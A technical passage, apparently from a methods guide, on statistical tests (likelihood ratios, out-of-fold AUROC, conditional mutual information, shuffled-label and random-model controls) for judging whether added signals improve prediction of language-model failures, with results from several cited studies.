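A table like this is all the builder needs with two yes-or-no signals and 1,000 cases. But most signals are continuous, and there are usually several, so no two outputs have exactly the same values. The following tests don't need outputs with identical values. In the formulas, $C$ is the confidence signal.

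### Correlation, regression and AUROC

**Rank correlation within each class** is the quickest check. The builder ranks the failures by $C$ and by $B$, then does the same for the successes. If $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of case $i$ among $n$ cases without ties,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

A correlation of 1 in both classes means that the two signals order the cases identically within each class. Lower values are hard to interpret. Suppose $B$ is $C$ plus random noise with three times the variance of $C$ within each class. Their correlation is 0.5, but $B$ adds nothing to $C$ because the noise is unrelated to failure. Conversely, Kim and colleagues' main signal had a correlation of about 0.9 with entropy on one dataset, with both classes pooled, and still added some information. This is because, in the Gaussian derivation for combined signals, the gain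 depends on the strength of each signal as well as on their correlation. In Zhang's study of blurred images, combining signals that were barely correlated gave no consistent gain.

**Nested logistic models** test added information directly. The builder fits one regression on $C$ and another on $C$ and $B$, and compares their log-likelihoods $\ell$:

$$\text{LR} = 2\,(\ell_{C,B} - \ell_{C})$$

If $B$ adds nothing and the regression on $C$ has the right form, LR follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom for each added weight. With one added weight, values above 3.84 are significant at the 5% level. LR is zero in the table's redundant case and about 28 in the informative case.

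The second regression still fits the informative case badly because it has no term for the interaction between $B$ and $C$. It predicts a failure rate of 23% for confident flagged outputs, which actually fail 50% of the time, and 20% for unflagged low-confidence outputs, which fail 40% of the time. Adding the product of $B$ and $C$ as a term corrects these predictions and raises LR to about 75.

The test can also give false positives. If the failure rate follows a curve in $C$ and the regression allows only a straight line, the square of $C$ will appear to add information, even though it is computed from $C$. Modelling $C$ flexibly, for example in ten bins, reduces this risk. With enough cases, even a negligible improvement becomes statistically significant, so the size of the improvement should be reported alongside LR.

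**The difference in out-of-fold AUROC** measures how much $B$ adds. An out-of-fold score comes from a predictor that was not trained on the case it scores. The builder computes these scores with and without $B$, using the same division of the data, and subtracts the AUROC without $B$ from the AUROC with it. To estimate the uncertainty, a paired bootstrap draws as many cases as there are in the data, with replacement, and computes the difference on that draw. The middle 95% of the differences from a few thousand draws give an interval. The builder scores both models on the same draw because an unusually hard set of cases lowers both AUROCs, and this shared variation cancels in the difference.

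If several questions concern one passage, the bootstrap should resample whole passages, because those questions aren't independent. Resampling fixed scores leaves out the variation from training the predictors on different cases. AUROC can hide a gain limited to a small group of outputs, because it averages over all pairs of failures and successes.

**DeLong's test** is a common way to check whether two AUROCs differ significantly, but it is unsuitable for nested models. It assumes that both scoring rules were fixed in advance. Fitting the two models on the test cases breaks this assumption and can inflate the larger model's AUROC by letting it fit noise. If $B$ adds nothing, its weight also approaches zero as the data grow, and the two models give nearly identical scores. The difference in AUROC and its standard error then shrink together, so their ratio doesn't follow the normal distribution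 that the test assumes. In practice, the test tends to be far too cautious and to miss signals that add information. It works well for comparing two separate signals, such as answer length and self-consistency. For nested models, the likelihood-ratio test is better for deciding whether $B$ adds anything, and the out-of-fold difference in AUROC is better for measuring how much.

### Residuals and the errors each signal catches

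**Residualising** removes from $B$ what confidence can predict. The builder regresses $B$ on $C$, subtracts the prediction $\hat{B}(C)$, and checks whether the rest still ranks failures above successes:

$$r_i = B_i - \hat{B}(C_i), \qquad \text{AUROC}(r) > 0.5\,?$$

This test can be wrong even with unlimited data. In the redundant case of the table, $B$ flags 80% of low-confidence outputs and 10% of high-confidence ones. If a flag counts as 1, the residuals are:

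| | Residual | Failures | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| High confidence, flagged | 0.9 | 6 | 54 |
| Low confidence, flagged | 0.2 | 128 | 192 |
| High confidence, not flagged | −0.1 | 54 | 486 |
| Low confidence, not flagged | −0.8 | 32 | 48 |

The average residual is zero at both confidence levels, as it should be, but a typical low-confidence output has a residual of 0.2 and a typical high-confidence output has −0.1. AUROC depends only on how the residuals are ranked, so it still reflects this difference between confidence levels and comes out at 0.59, even though $B$ adds no information. Continuous signals can have the same problem if their spread or skew changes with confidence. Computing the AUROC separately within narrow bands of confidence avoids the problem and gives exactly 0.5 at both levels in this example.

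**Comparing the errors caught** is easier to explain to users. Both signals flag the same number of outputs, and the builder counts the failures that only $B$ catches, $n_B$, and those that only $C$ catches, $n_C$. McNemar's test asks whether the two counts differ by more than chance:

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(n_B - n_C)^2}{n_B + n_C}$$

This tests which signal catches more failures, not whether they complement each other. If each signal catches 50 failures that the other misses, the statistic is zero, even though using both might help a great deal. A large $n_B$ isn't proof of added information, because flagging outputs at random also catches some failures that confidence misses. In the redundant case, $B$ catches 6 of the confident failures but also flags 54 confident successes. So 10% of the confident outputs it flags are failures, the same as the failure rate of all confident outputs.

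### Measuring the information

**Conditional mutual information** measures how much $B$ reduces the uncertainty about failure once $C$ is known:

$$I(z;B\mid C) = \sum_{c,b,z} P(c,b,z)\,\ln\frac{P(z\mid b,c)}{P(z\mid c)}$$

Conditional mutual information is zero exactly when $B$ adds nothing, whatever the shape of the relationship. It is 0 in the redundant case and about 0.038 nats in the informative case. For tables like this one, the estimate equals the likelihood-ratio statistic (LR) with all interactions included, divided by twice the number of cases.

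However, estimates from limited data are too high. With 1,000 cases and both signals in ten bins, the estimate for a useless $B$ would average about 0.045 nats, which is more than the real value in the informative case. A builder can correct for this by shuffling $B$ among outputs with similar confidence and recomputing the estimate.

Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, break this quantity down for a related problem, choosing which language models should vote on a true-or-false question. Their result also applies to failure flags if $z$ takes the place of the correct answer and each flag the place of a model's vote. Let $E_B$ and $E_C$ record whether each flag is wrong. If the chance of a wrong flag doesn't depend on whether the output is a failure, including jointly for both flags, then

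$$I(z;B\mid C) = \underbrace{I(z;B)}_{\text{accuracy}} - \underbrace{I(B;C)}_{\text{redundancy}} + \underbrace{I(E_B;E_C)}_{\text{shared error}}$$

The last term has a plus sign because, for a fixed amount of redundancy, shared errors help. Knowing how two flags tend to go wrong together makes their combination easier to interpret. Turkmen and colleagues point out that selection rules that only reward accuracy and penalise overlap leave this term out.

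The condition often fails for failure signals. In the redundant case, $B$ is wrong on 39% of the failures and 32% of the successes. Replacing the last term with $I(B;C\mid z)$, the dependence between the signals within each class, removes the need for the condition. For the redundant case this gives $0.031 - 0.269 + 0.238 = 0$ nats, so there is no added information.

**Partial information decomposition** divides the information that two signals have about failure into four parts that can't be negative. Redundant information is available from either signal, unique information from only one of them (one part for each signal), and synergistic information only from both together. As Halder, Zhang and Dutta (2026), in *Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition*, set out, these parts satisfy

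$$I(z;B) = \text{Uni}_B + \text{Red} \qquad\qquad I(z;B\mid C) = \text{Uni}_B + \text{Syn}$$

In the redundant case, the second quantity is zero, so both of its parts are zero and all 0.031 nats of $B$'s information about failure are redundant.

The standard example of synergy is exclusive-or, where the result is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. Suppose half of the questions about pictures require attention to several places and the other half to one place. In both groups, the model's attention map shows several clusters half of the time. If the model fails exactly when the map doesn't match the question, neither the type of question nor the number of clusters predicts failure alone, but together they predict it perfectly. They provide 1 bit of information about failure, all of it synergistic. A logistic regression on both signals without a product term would do no better than chance,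 and someone who first discards every signal with an AUROC near 0.5 would discard both.

The equations above generally leave one part undetermined, so the decomposition needs a further definition. Halder and colleagues use a common one, which defines the unique information $\text{Uni}_B$ as the smallest value of $I(z;B\mid C)$ over all joint distributions that preserve each signal's relationship to $z$. Other definitions can divide the same total differently, but they don't change the sum $\text{Uni}_B + \text{Syn}$, which determines whether $B$ is worth adding.

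The parts are also hard to estimate when the signals are long lists of numbers. In *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models*, Xiu, Luo and Nakayama (2026) train neural networks to estimate them, restrict the model's output to a few answer options and run the model again with the image or the text replaced by noise. They decompose information about the model's answer and don't use the correct answers. High synergy in their results therefore means that the model combines image and text, not that the two together reveal its errors. A builder would have to repeat the analysis with $z$ as the target.

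### Why importance scores and ablations mislead

Many papers rank signals by their importance in a fitted predictor, or remove one signal at a time and report how much performance drops. Both methods are misleading when signals correlate.

Drop-one ablation, which Zhao and colleagues used on their graph statistics, understates the contribution of signals that overlap. If a predictor uses only the confidence signal from the table and an exact copy of it, removing either one leaves the AUROC at 0.71, but removing both lowers it to 0.5.

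Importance scores in a random forest go wrong in a different way. Each split can use only a signal from a random selection, and the signal used gets the credit. Confidence and its copy would share the credit, so a signal with many near-copies can rank below a weaker one that has none. In the redundant case of the table, $B$ also gets too high a score, because it is the best substitute at splits where confidence is not available. Permutation importance, which shuffles one signal and measures the loss, also creates combinations that never occur, such as high confidence in the original signal and low confidence in the copy.

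Starting with the signals that need little computation and then adding the ones that need more as a group is more informative. Ye and Durrett did this with their control without attributions. The result measures what the added group contributes to that baseline, so the baseline should include every signal the user could get without extra computation. Removing correlated signals as a group prevents one from making up for the loss of another.

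### Masking attention heads

Kim and colleagues' signal measures whether an answer depends on a few particular attention heads. The model first writes its answer normally. The researchers then switch off each head in one layer with a probability of 15%, recompute the probabilities of the same answer, and repeat this with 40 random selections. For each token they compute

$$\text{MI} = H(\bar{p}) - \frac{1}{40}\sum_{s=1}^{40} H(p_s)$$

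where $p_s$ contains the token probabilities in run $s$, $\bar{p}$ is their average and $H$ is entropy. Suppose two tokens are possible. If every run gives each a probability of 0.5, the model is uncertain but the runs agree, and MI is 0. If half of the runs give 0.9 and 0.1 and the other half 0.1 and 0.9, the average is the same, but MI is 0.37 nats. The score also discounts disagreements between similar tokens, such as "sleep" and "sleeping", and is then averaged over the answer.

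The researchers expected this fragility to reveal errors when the model must find the answer in a given text, because attention heads move information from the text to the answer. They expected it to work less well when the model answers from memory, since earlier research locates much of a model's stored knowledge in its feed-forward layers.

They tested the added information over two free signals, the probability of the whole answer and its entropy. BabiQA has simple invented stories and CoQA has conversations about a passage. The SQuAD questions came with their passages, while the TriviaQA questions came without any documents, so the model had to answer from memory. The table shows the AUROC of the residual and the gain in out-of-fold AUROC, with 95% intervals:

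| Dataset | Base model | Residual | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| BabiQA | Qwen3-4B | 0.589 (0.547 to 0.627) | 0.020 (0.008 to 0.032) |
| BabiQA | Qwen3-8B | 0.603 (0.558 to 0.641) | 0.019 (0.009 to 0.029) |
| CoQA | Qwen3-4B | 0.549 (0.501 to 0.595) | 0.018 (0.005 to 0.031) |
| CoQA | Qwen3-8B | 0.517 (0.472 to 0.560) | 0.007 (0.000 to 0.015) |
| SQuAD | Qwen3-4B | 0.550 (0.516 to 0.584) | 0.007 (0.000 to 0.015) |
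| SQuAD | Qwen3-8B | 0.543 (0.504 to 0.586) | 0.004 (−0.006 to 0.014) |
| TriviaQA | Qwen3-4B | 0.495 (0.465 to 0.524) | −0.001 (−0.003 to 0.000) |
| TriviaQA | Qwen3-8B | 0.511 (0.475 to 0.547) | 0.002 (−0.002 to 0.006) |

Kim and colleagues rely on the residuals, which exceed chance in five of the six tests with a given text. One of the five is uncertain because the SQuAD result for Qwen3-4B fell to 0.501 when they drew new random masks. The worked table also shows that a useless signal can have a residual AUROC of 0.59, so the gains are safer evidence. The gains are clearly above zero in three of the six tests, and none exceeds 0.02. The signal seems to add a little information on BabiQA and, for one model, on CoQA.

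Used alone, fragility had a higher prediction rejection ratio than answer probability in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset where the model was given a text. One of the two exceptions was Llama 2 7B on BabiQA, where the ratio was 0.27 for fragility and 0.58 for answer probability. Masking heads hardly changed this model's output, so right and wrong answers both had fragility scores near zero. On TriviaQA, where no text was given, fragility had a lower ratio than answer probability for three models and an equal one for the fourth.

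To separate the effect of the passage from other differences between the datasets, the researchers also tested SQuAD with its passages removed. With the passage, fragility was 0.034 behind the answer's probability (95% interval −0.078 to 0.010), and without it, 0.054 behind (−0.088 to −0.021). The researchers took this as confirmation that the passage matters, because only the second difference is significant. But the differences are only 0.02 apart and their intervals overlap widely, so this test is weak evidence.

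**Confident errors.** The most practical result concerns answers that the model gives with high probability. The researchers took the more probable half of the answers and withheld half of those, using either fragility or entropy:

| Dataset | Failure rate before | After filtering by fragility | After filtering by entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BabiQA | 16.0% | 5.6% | 9.2% |
| CoQA | 13.6% | 7.2% | 10.8% |
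| TriviaQA | 34.4% | 14.7% | 13.3% |

The paper emphasises that fragility roughly halves the failure rate, but it also does so on TriviaQA, where it adds no information. Only the comparison with entropy shows whether fragility adds information. If the filter used the same 1,000 questions per dataset as the related tests, about 250 answers remained. In that case, filtering by fragility left 14 failures on BabiQA, compared with 23 for entropy, and 18 on CoQA, compared with 27. Another useful baseline would be a stricter threshold on the probability itself that also keeps a quarter of the answers.

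When Kim and colleagues added fragility to a logistic regression on probability and entropy, the failure rates at 70%, 80% and 90% coverage didn't measurably improve. They attribute this to the signal being concentrated among confident answers, which a single fit to all answers can't exploit. The informative case in the worked table has the same structure, and adding a product term solves the problem there. Fragility is also less able to help at coverage of 70% or more, because the system then withholds mostly low-confidence answers.

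The masked runs take about 16 times as much computation as scoring the answer once. The complete procedure took 6.35 seconds per CoQA question, compared with 4.14 seconds for the probability alone and 8.73 seconds for semantic entropy, which samples ten answers and measures how much their meanings vary.

### The hedging ratio on an on-device model

A signal can also turn out to repeat something as simple as the length of the answer. Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026), in *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, audited the model of about 3 billion parameters that Apple lets app developers run on users' devices. Developers have no access to its probabilities or activations, so the researchers looked for signals in its text. One was the hedge-to-verify ratio, which compares expressions of doubt with expressions of checking in the model's written reasoning. They tested it on TriviaQA and GSM8K:

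| Signal | AUROC on TriviaQA | AUROC on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.529 | 0.519 |
| Hedge-to-verify ratio | 0.543 | 0.590 |
| Answer length | 0.513 | 0.680 |
| Self-consistency, five samples | 0.749 | 0.789 |

On GSM8K, the ratio alone was better than chance, with a 95% interval of 0.523 to 0.657. Pandey and colleagues then controlled for answer length in three ways. In a regression on the ratio and answer length, the ratio's weight was not significant (p = 0.69 on TriviaQA and 0.98 on GSM8K). A likelihood-ratio test gave the same p-values. After they removed the part of the ratio that length could predict, its AUROC was 0.449 on TriviaQA and 0.502 on GSM8K.

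Two of the three tests that the paper presents as converging, testing a single weight and comparing the models with and without it, are equivalent, which is why their p-values match. The TriviaQA result also provides little information about length, since neither signal predicted failure there. The GSM8K result does show redundancy, because the ratio predicted failure on its own but not once length was known. In earlier work by the same researchers on larger reasoning models, the ratio had done better than length, so its value depends on the base model.

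A non-significant result doesn't prove that a signal adds nothing. The interval for the GSM8K residual runs from 0.423 to 0.582, so a small effect is still possible. An equivalence test can support a claim of no useful effect. The researcher chooses in advance the smallest effect that would matter and checks whether the whole interval lies below it. Pandey and colleagues used this approach to test whether 15 visible features of an answer, such as length, readability and hedging, distinguish confident errors from confident correct answers. They set the limit at an AUROC of 0.60, and their best classifier reached 0.566, with a 95% interval of 0.545 to 0.588. They describe this as indistinguishable from chance, but the interval excludes 0.5, so the features do contain a little information, though less than the researchers consider useful.

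That limit would also change the interpretation of Kim and colleagues' results, because five of their six residual AUROCs with a given text are below 0.60. They count values of 0.54 to 0.59 as added information, but they test whether a signal adds anything at all, while the other study tests whether the effect is large enough to use.

### Internal activations and stated confidence

Kumaran and colleagues found the largest gains of the three studies, but mostly in predicting something other than failure. They had Gemma 3 27B answer 7,227 trivia questions and state its confidence. Later they showed the model its own answer and asked whether it was correct, yes or no. They trained linear probes on the activations at the line break after the answer. Because the model processes text from left to right, these activations can't depend on the later request to check the answer.

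For predicting the yes-or-no verdict, the log-probability of the answer alone had an AUROC of 0.668. Adding stated confidence raised this to 0.832, with an LR of 839. The researchers then compared the probe with the best combination of such signals:

| Target | Best combination without activations | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict, all answers | 0.908 | 0.986 |
| Verdict, wrong answers only | 0.715 | 0.958 |
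| Whether the model changes a wrong answer | 0.901 | 0.921 |
| Whether the changed answer is right | 0.475 | 0.614 |

The activations have 5,376 dimensions, so a probe tested on its own training cases could look excellent by chance. To avoid this, Kumaran and colleagues used only out-of-fold probe scores in the regressions. Adding the probe score to the signals in the first row gave an LR of 1,100, which is very strong evidence that the probe adds information about the verdict.

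However, the combination predicts wrong answers less well than it should. It reached 0.715, while stated confidence alone reached 0.737 on the same target, and a regression that includes stated confidence should do at least about as well. But this shortfall is far too small to explain the probe's advantage.

The verdict predicts failure imperfectly, because the model accepted 68% of its wrong answers as well as 98% of its right ones. As a failure flag, it catches 32% of failures and wrongly flags 2% of successes, which gives an AUROC of 0.65. A probe that predicted every verdict perfectly and returned only yes or no would have the same AUROC. Stated confidence and log-probability predicted failure better, with AUROCs of 0.74 and 0.76. The probe's continuous score may do better than a yes-or-no flag, but the probes targeted the verdict, the change of answer and the correctness of the second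 answer, not the correctness of the first. In Kumaran's later test on Gemma 4 31B, where correctness was the target, activations had no advantage over a combination of confidence signals.

A user could also ask the model for its verdict, which takes one extra query and no labelled cases. The difference between the log-probabilities of "yes" and "no" correlated with the probe score at 0.91 and predicted a change of answer with an AUROC of 0.907, compared with 0.921 for the probe.

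The last row of the table is closest to failure prediction because its target is whether an answer is right. It covers 856 wrong answers that the model changed, about a third of them to a correct one. Adding the probe score to the other signals gave an LR of 9.5, which is significant but small. As a control, the researchers trained a classifier on the words and lengths of the question and answer. It predicted whether the second answer was correct with an AUROC of 0.585, which they describe as near chance. If it used the same 856 cases, the probe's AUROC of 0.614 has a 95% interval of roughly ±0.04, so the probe may hardly be better than this text classifier. The effect was larger in Qwen 2.5 7B, where the probe reached an AUROC of 0.774 and the combination without activations reached 0.568.

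## Checking the predictor on new data and setting its threshold

A signal can appear to add information because it happened to fit the cases the builder tested it on. It can also work on those cases but fail on a new dataset. It makes sense to rule out a chance fit before testing whether the signal transfers to other datasets.

### Splitting the cases and choosing the signals

Cases that share a source should all go into either the training data or the test data. Suppose five questions concern one confusing passage of 143 words, and the base model gets most of them wrong. If three of the five questions are in the training data and two are in the test data, a decision tree can learn that cases with a 143-word passage tend to fail. This rule works on the two test questions, but not on new passages. The same applies to frames from one drive, steps of one solution and paraphrases of one question.

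Duplicated examples cause a similar problem. Gulati and Wunder trained a probe that reads attention heads while a model judges its own answer. To balance the classes, they duplicated cases from the rarer class before setting aside some of the training data for validation, so copies of the same answer could end up in both the training and validation sets. They note that this may have made the validation scores too optimistic but did not affect the test data.

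The builder should use only the training data to make every choice, including the signals, the layer, the token position and the classifier's settings. Gulati and Wunder picked 32 heads this way and kept one configuration for all models, datasets and review budgets. If there are too few cases for a separate test set, the builder can use nested cross-validation, which repeats the whole selection for each fold using only the other folds. Selecting signals once on all the data and cross-validating only the final classifier is not enough, because the test cases have already influenced the selection.

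A small calculation shows how much this matters. On $n_f$ failures and $n_s$ successes, the AUROC of a useless signal varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{n_f + n_s + 1}{12\,n_f\,n_s}}$$

which is 0.068 for 20 failures and 180 successes. If the builder tries $k$ independent useless signals and keeps the best, its expected AUROC is about $0.5 + m_k\sigma$. Here $m_k$ is the expected maximum of $k$ draws from a standard normal distribution: 1.54 for 10 draws, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000. With nine successes per failure, this gives:

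| Useless signals tried | 20 failures | 100 failures | 500 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| 100 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| 1,000 | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.54 |

Each of these winners has an expected AUROC of 0.50 on new cases. If the builder also accepts signals that point the opposite way, 100 signals give about 200 chances, and the figure for 20 failures rises from 0.67 to 0.69. Real signals overlap, so 100 of them give fewer independent chances than assumed in the table. But a search over layers, token positions and attention heads easily produces thousands of candidates.

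### Holding out whole tasks and base models

A random split measures only how well the predictor works on more of the same data. To estimate how well it will work on a new task, the builder has to train it on all the tasks but one and test it on that one. For example, when Zhao and colleagues applied their attribution-graph predictors to another kind of problem, most did worse than the best confidence score.

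Gulati and Wunder moved their probe between GSM8K and MATH, a set of competition problems. Their baseline is the probability the model gives to "yes" when a prompt asks whether its answer is right, which requires no training. They also trained a classifier on seven surface features of the solution, such as its length and number of digits. These are the AUROCs:

| Base model | Tested on | Probability of "yes" | Probe, same training set | Probe, other training set | Surface features, other training set |
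|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | GSM8K | 0.848 | 0.879 | 0.808 | 0.738 |
| Gemma 3 12B | MATH | 0.822 | 0.914 | 0.808 | 0.801 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | GSM8K | 0.873 | 0.858 | 0.819 | 0.711 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | MATH | 0.848 | 0.888 | 0.763 | 0.772 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | GSM8K | 0.697 | 0.813 | 0.757 | 0.692 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MATH | 0.696 | 0.865 | 0.595 | 0.771 |

Training the probe on the other set lowered its score by between 0.040 and 0.270, and in five of six cases the probe then did worse than the probability of "yes". The score of the surface features fell by at most 0.030. For Llama on MATH, the surface features did better than both the transferred probe and the untrained baseline, so the predictor that does best on familiar data can do worst on new data.

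Controlling for text length can make transfer worse. In another version of the probe, Gulati and Wunder fitted a regression on the training set to predict the activations from surface features, then subtracted its predictions from the activations. If length and activations are related differently in the new set, this subtraction introduces an error. The AUROC for Llama on MATH fell from 0.595 to 0.448, although the experiment doesn't prove that this error caused the drop.

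Leaving one base model out of the predictor's training data shows how the predictor is likely to perform when someone replaces the base model. Bottman, Liu and Richardson (2026) did this in *Operadic consistency* with twelve models of 4 to 671 billion parameters. Their signal uses only the model's text, so it can be compared across models. Signals based on activations are harder to test this way, because the seventh attention head of one model has no counterpart in another.

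The signal compares two ways of answering a question. The model first answers a question such as "Who was First Lady when World War 2 ended?" directly. It then answers sub-questions in separate prompts, here when the war ended and who was First Lady at that time. The score is high if the two final answers agree. Agreement doesn't guarantee a correct answer. One question asked which place gets the most rain in the area of a certain school. The answer was "Coastal mountains" both ways, while the reference answer was "the Coast Range". For these twelve models, the sub-questions came from human annotations, which a user would normally not have.

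For each of the twelve models, the researchers fitted a logistic regression on data from the other eleven. The regression combined the new signal with self-consistency, measured as the agreement among three answers the model reached by reasoning step by step. They repeated this with five models that always reason at length, extracting the sub-questions from the models' own reasoning. The table shows the gain over self-consistency alone, with 95% intervals where available. The accuracy–coverage area is the average accuracy of the retained answers over all levels of coverage.

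| Dataset | Twelve models: AUROC | Twelve models: accuracy–coverage area | Five reasoning models: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | +0.092 | +0.095 (0.074 to 0.116) | |
| MuSiQue | +0.153 (0.138 to 0.172) | +0.086 (0.074 to 0.100) | +0.052 (0.022 to 0.085) |
| StrategyQA | +0.164 | +0.096 (0.083 to 0.111) | +0.050 (0.028 to 0.072) |
| DROP | +0.117 | +0.086 (0.069 to 0.103) | +0.071 (0.023 to 0.129) |
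| GSM8K | | | +0.134 (0.071 to 0.180) |

All the intervals for the twelve models exclude zero, so the gain carries over to models the regression has never seen. Its size is less certain because the failure label applies to the direct answer, which the twelve models give without reasoning, while the self-consistency baseline only compares the three reasoned answers with one another. If all three are right and the direct answer is wrong, self-consistency is high even though the model failed. The new signal can detect such failures because it includes the direct answer. A fairer baseline would be the share of reasoned answers that match the direct one. In the reasoning models, the direct answer also comes from reasoning, and the gains on the three shared datasets are indeed smaller.

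Bottman and colleagues say the comparison uses equal compute because each signal takes three model calls, but the combination needs the calls for both signals. When the baseline is self-consistency over ten answers, the combination's gains are smaller but still clearly positive for the twelve models. For the reasoning models, the intervals on StrategyQA and DROP now include zero. The regression was also trained on other models' answers to the same questions. It can hardly memorise questions with only two signals, but a predictor with thousands of inputs could, so that predictor would need a test that holds out both the model and the questions.

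### Intervals and the number of comparisons

A bootstrap interval describes only the variation that the researcher resampled. Bottman and colleagues resampled the per-model differences, so their intervals describe how the gain varies from model to model. This is the right choice for a new model, but bootstrap intervals are too narrow with only five models. If all five differences are positive, no resample can have a negative average. An interval based on the t-distribution would be about 1.6 times as wide, and the interval for the reasoning models on DROP would then include zero.

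Gulati and Wunder's paired bootstrap covers only the variation between test cases. To include the variation from training, a builder can repeat the selection and training on resampled training data. Grouping in the test data can also make estimates much less precise. If 100 passages have five questions each and failures within a passage have a correlation of 0.4, the 500 questions give about as precise an estimate of the failure rate as 192 independent ones.

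Testing many signals also requires a stricter standard for each one. With 20 failures and 180 successes, a useless signal has a 5% chance of an AUROC above 0.61, so about five of 100 useless signals will exceed it. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, which raises the required AUROC to about 0.72 for 100 tests. Many useful signals would also fall below 0.72, which is a reason to choose a few signals in advance or collect more failures. The number of tests has to include the layers and settings that the builder tried and abandoned.

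Testing on several datasets also calls for a correction for multiple comparisons. Gulati and Wunder report results for six combinations of model and dataset without one. If there were no real effects and the tests were independent, there would be a 26% chance that at least one of six 95% intervals excluded zero. In their main comparison, however, the probe does better in all six combinations. Judging by the widths of the intervals, every difference except the one for Qwen2.5 on GSM8K would be significant after a Bonferroni correction.

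### Shuffled labels and random models

Running a whole test procedure on data where it should find nothing can reveal errors that are hard to spot by reading the code. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a 2009 study that showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. An analysis that was standard at the time found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it didn't correct for the number of regions tested.

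The paper reproduces this with BERT, an early language model, after replacing all its weights with random numbers. The activations for 300 film reviews still correlated significantly with whether a review was positive. Correcting for multiple tests should remove these correlations, but other false findings are harder to remove. In a larger test with 1,000 sentences, probes on every layer of the trained BERT predicted sentiment much better than guessing. None was statistically distinguishable from probes on 100 randomly initialised copies, although the later layers showed a trend towards doing better than the copies.

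To make this a formal test, the researcher runs the same method on $B$ altered versions, records the result $T_b$ each time, and compares these with the real result $T$:

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \geq T\}}{B+1}$$

If 3 of 100 altered versions do at least as well as the real one, $p$ is $4/101 \approx 0.04$. With 20 versions, the smallest possible $p$ is 0.048, which is low enough for one test but not for several.

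*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* doesn't test failure predictors, but both of the following controls can be adapted to them.

The builder randomly shuffles the failure labels $z$ and repeats every step, including the choice of signals and settings. The AUROC should average 0.5 over many shuffles. If related cases tend to fail together, the builder should exchange the labels of whole groups, because shuffling single cases makes chance results look less variable than they are. Shuffling can also correct for the number of signals. The builder records the highest AUROC among all the signals in each shuffle, then compares the best signal's AUROC on the real labels with these maxima. Unlike a Bonferroni correction, this accounts for overlap between signals.

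The builder runs the same inputs and trained-model outputs through a randomly initialised copy of the model, then trains a new predictor on the copy's signals and the original failure labels. The copy has learned no facts, but its activations still depend on which words the text contains and how many there are. If the new predictor does as well as the original one, the original may be using only such properties of the text.

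Total attention to the image shows what this control could reveal. A random network spreads its attention roughly evenly. LLaVA-1.5 represents an image as 576 patches, so with perfectly even attention, the image's share for a word at position $t$ after a prompt of $p$ tokens would be

$$\frac{576}{576 + p + t}$$

This falls steadily as $t$ grows, so it ranks words exactly by their position in the caption. Chen and colleagues found that position predicts hallucinations in LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions at least as well as the trained model's attention to the image, so the random copy should do about as well as the trained model.

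The two controls together lead to different conclusions:

| Result | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| Shuffled labels average well above 0.5 | Test cases influenced the training or selection, or the builder reports the best of many results |
| The real result is no better than the usual range for shuffled labels | There is no evidence that the signals predict failure |
| The real result beats shuffled labels but not the random model | The signals may reflect only the text, and a cheaper text classifier could replace them |
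| The real result beats both | What the model learned in training contributes to the prediction |

Even in the last case, the signals may only repeat output confidence. It also matters which weights are randomised. In another test in the paper, the coordinates of places were predicted from a small language model, both as trained and with everything except the initial word vectors randomised. The word vectors alone explained about 45% of the variance. The trained model's final layers did clearly better than those of the partly random model, which supports a claim about the layers but not about the word vectors.

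### Results by type of failure

Chen and colleagues sorted the objects that LLaVA-1.5-13B hallucinated in its captions into two types. They replaced the photograph with a blank grey image, kept the caption, and checked whether the model still predicted the same word. If it did, they called the hallucination language-based, because the text was enough to produce it. Otherwise the error depended on the image. They then compared five internal signals with two output scores, the entropy and the negative log-probability of the word.

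On language-based errors, all five internal signals had a higher AUPR than the output scores, by 0.12 to 0.24. Word position could also beat the output scores on these errors. On errors that depended on the image, the output scores did about as well as the best internal signals and up to 0.11 better than some others.

Part of the difference probably comes from how the researchers sorted the errors. A model that predicts a word without the image usually gives it a high probability with the image too, so language-based errors are likely to include many confident ones, which output scores miss by definition.

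A pooled score hides the difference because it is an average over the types. If a share $w$ of the failures is language-based and both types are compared with the same successes, then

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{pooled}} = w\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{language}} + (1-w)\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{image}}$$

These invented values show what can happen:

| | Language-based | Image-dependent | Pooled, $w = 0.7$ | Pooled, $w = 0.3$ |
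|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal signal | 0.88 | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Output score | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.71 |

A benchmark where most failures are language-based would favour the internal signal, but the output score would do slightly better for a user whose failures mostly depend on the image. AUPR can't be averaged in this way because it changes with the base rate, so we can use Chen and colleagues' AUPR values to compare methods on one type of error, but not to compare the two types.

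Signals that detect different failures are also good candidates for combining. Chen and colleagues trained logistic regressions on captions for 5,000 other images, adding groups of signals in steps. Word position with two attention signals had an AUPR of 0.53, hardly more than position alone. Adding two signals that compare the word with the image patches raised it to 0.61, and a third, based on predicting the word from the patches, raised it to 0.66. Adding the two output scores raised it to 0.71, even though they were among the weaker signals by themselves. The AUROC of this full combination was 0.89, 0.06 higher than for position alone.

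The grey-image check needs no labels, so a builder could run it on new captions and use the result as another signal. Adding the product of this signal and output confidence to the regression would let it give confidence more weight when the word depends on the image.

### Setting the threshold

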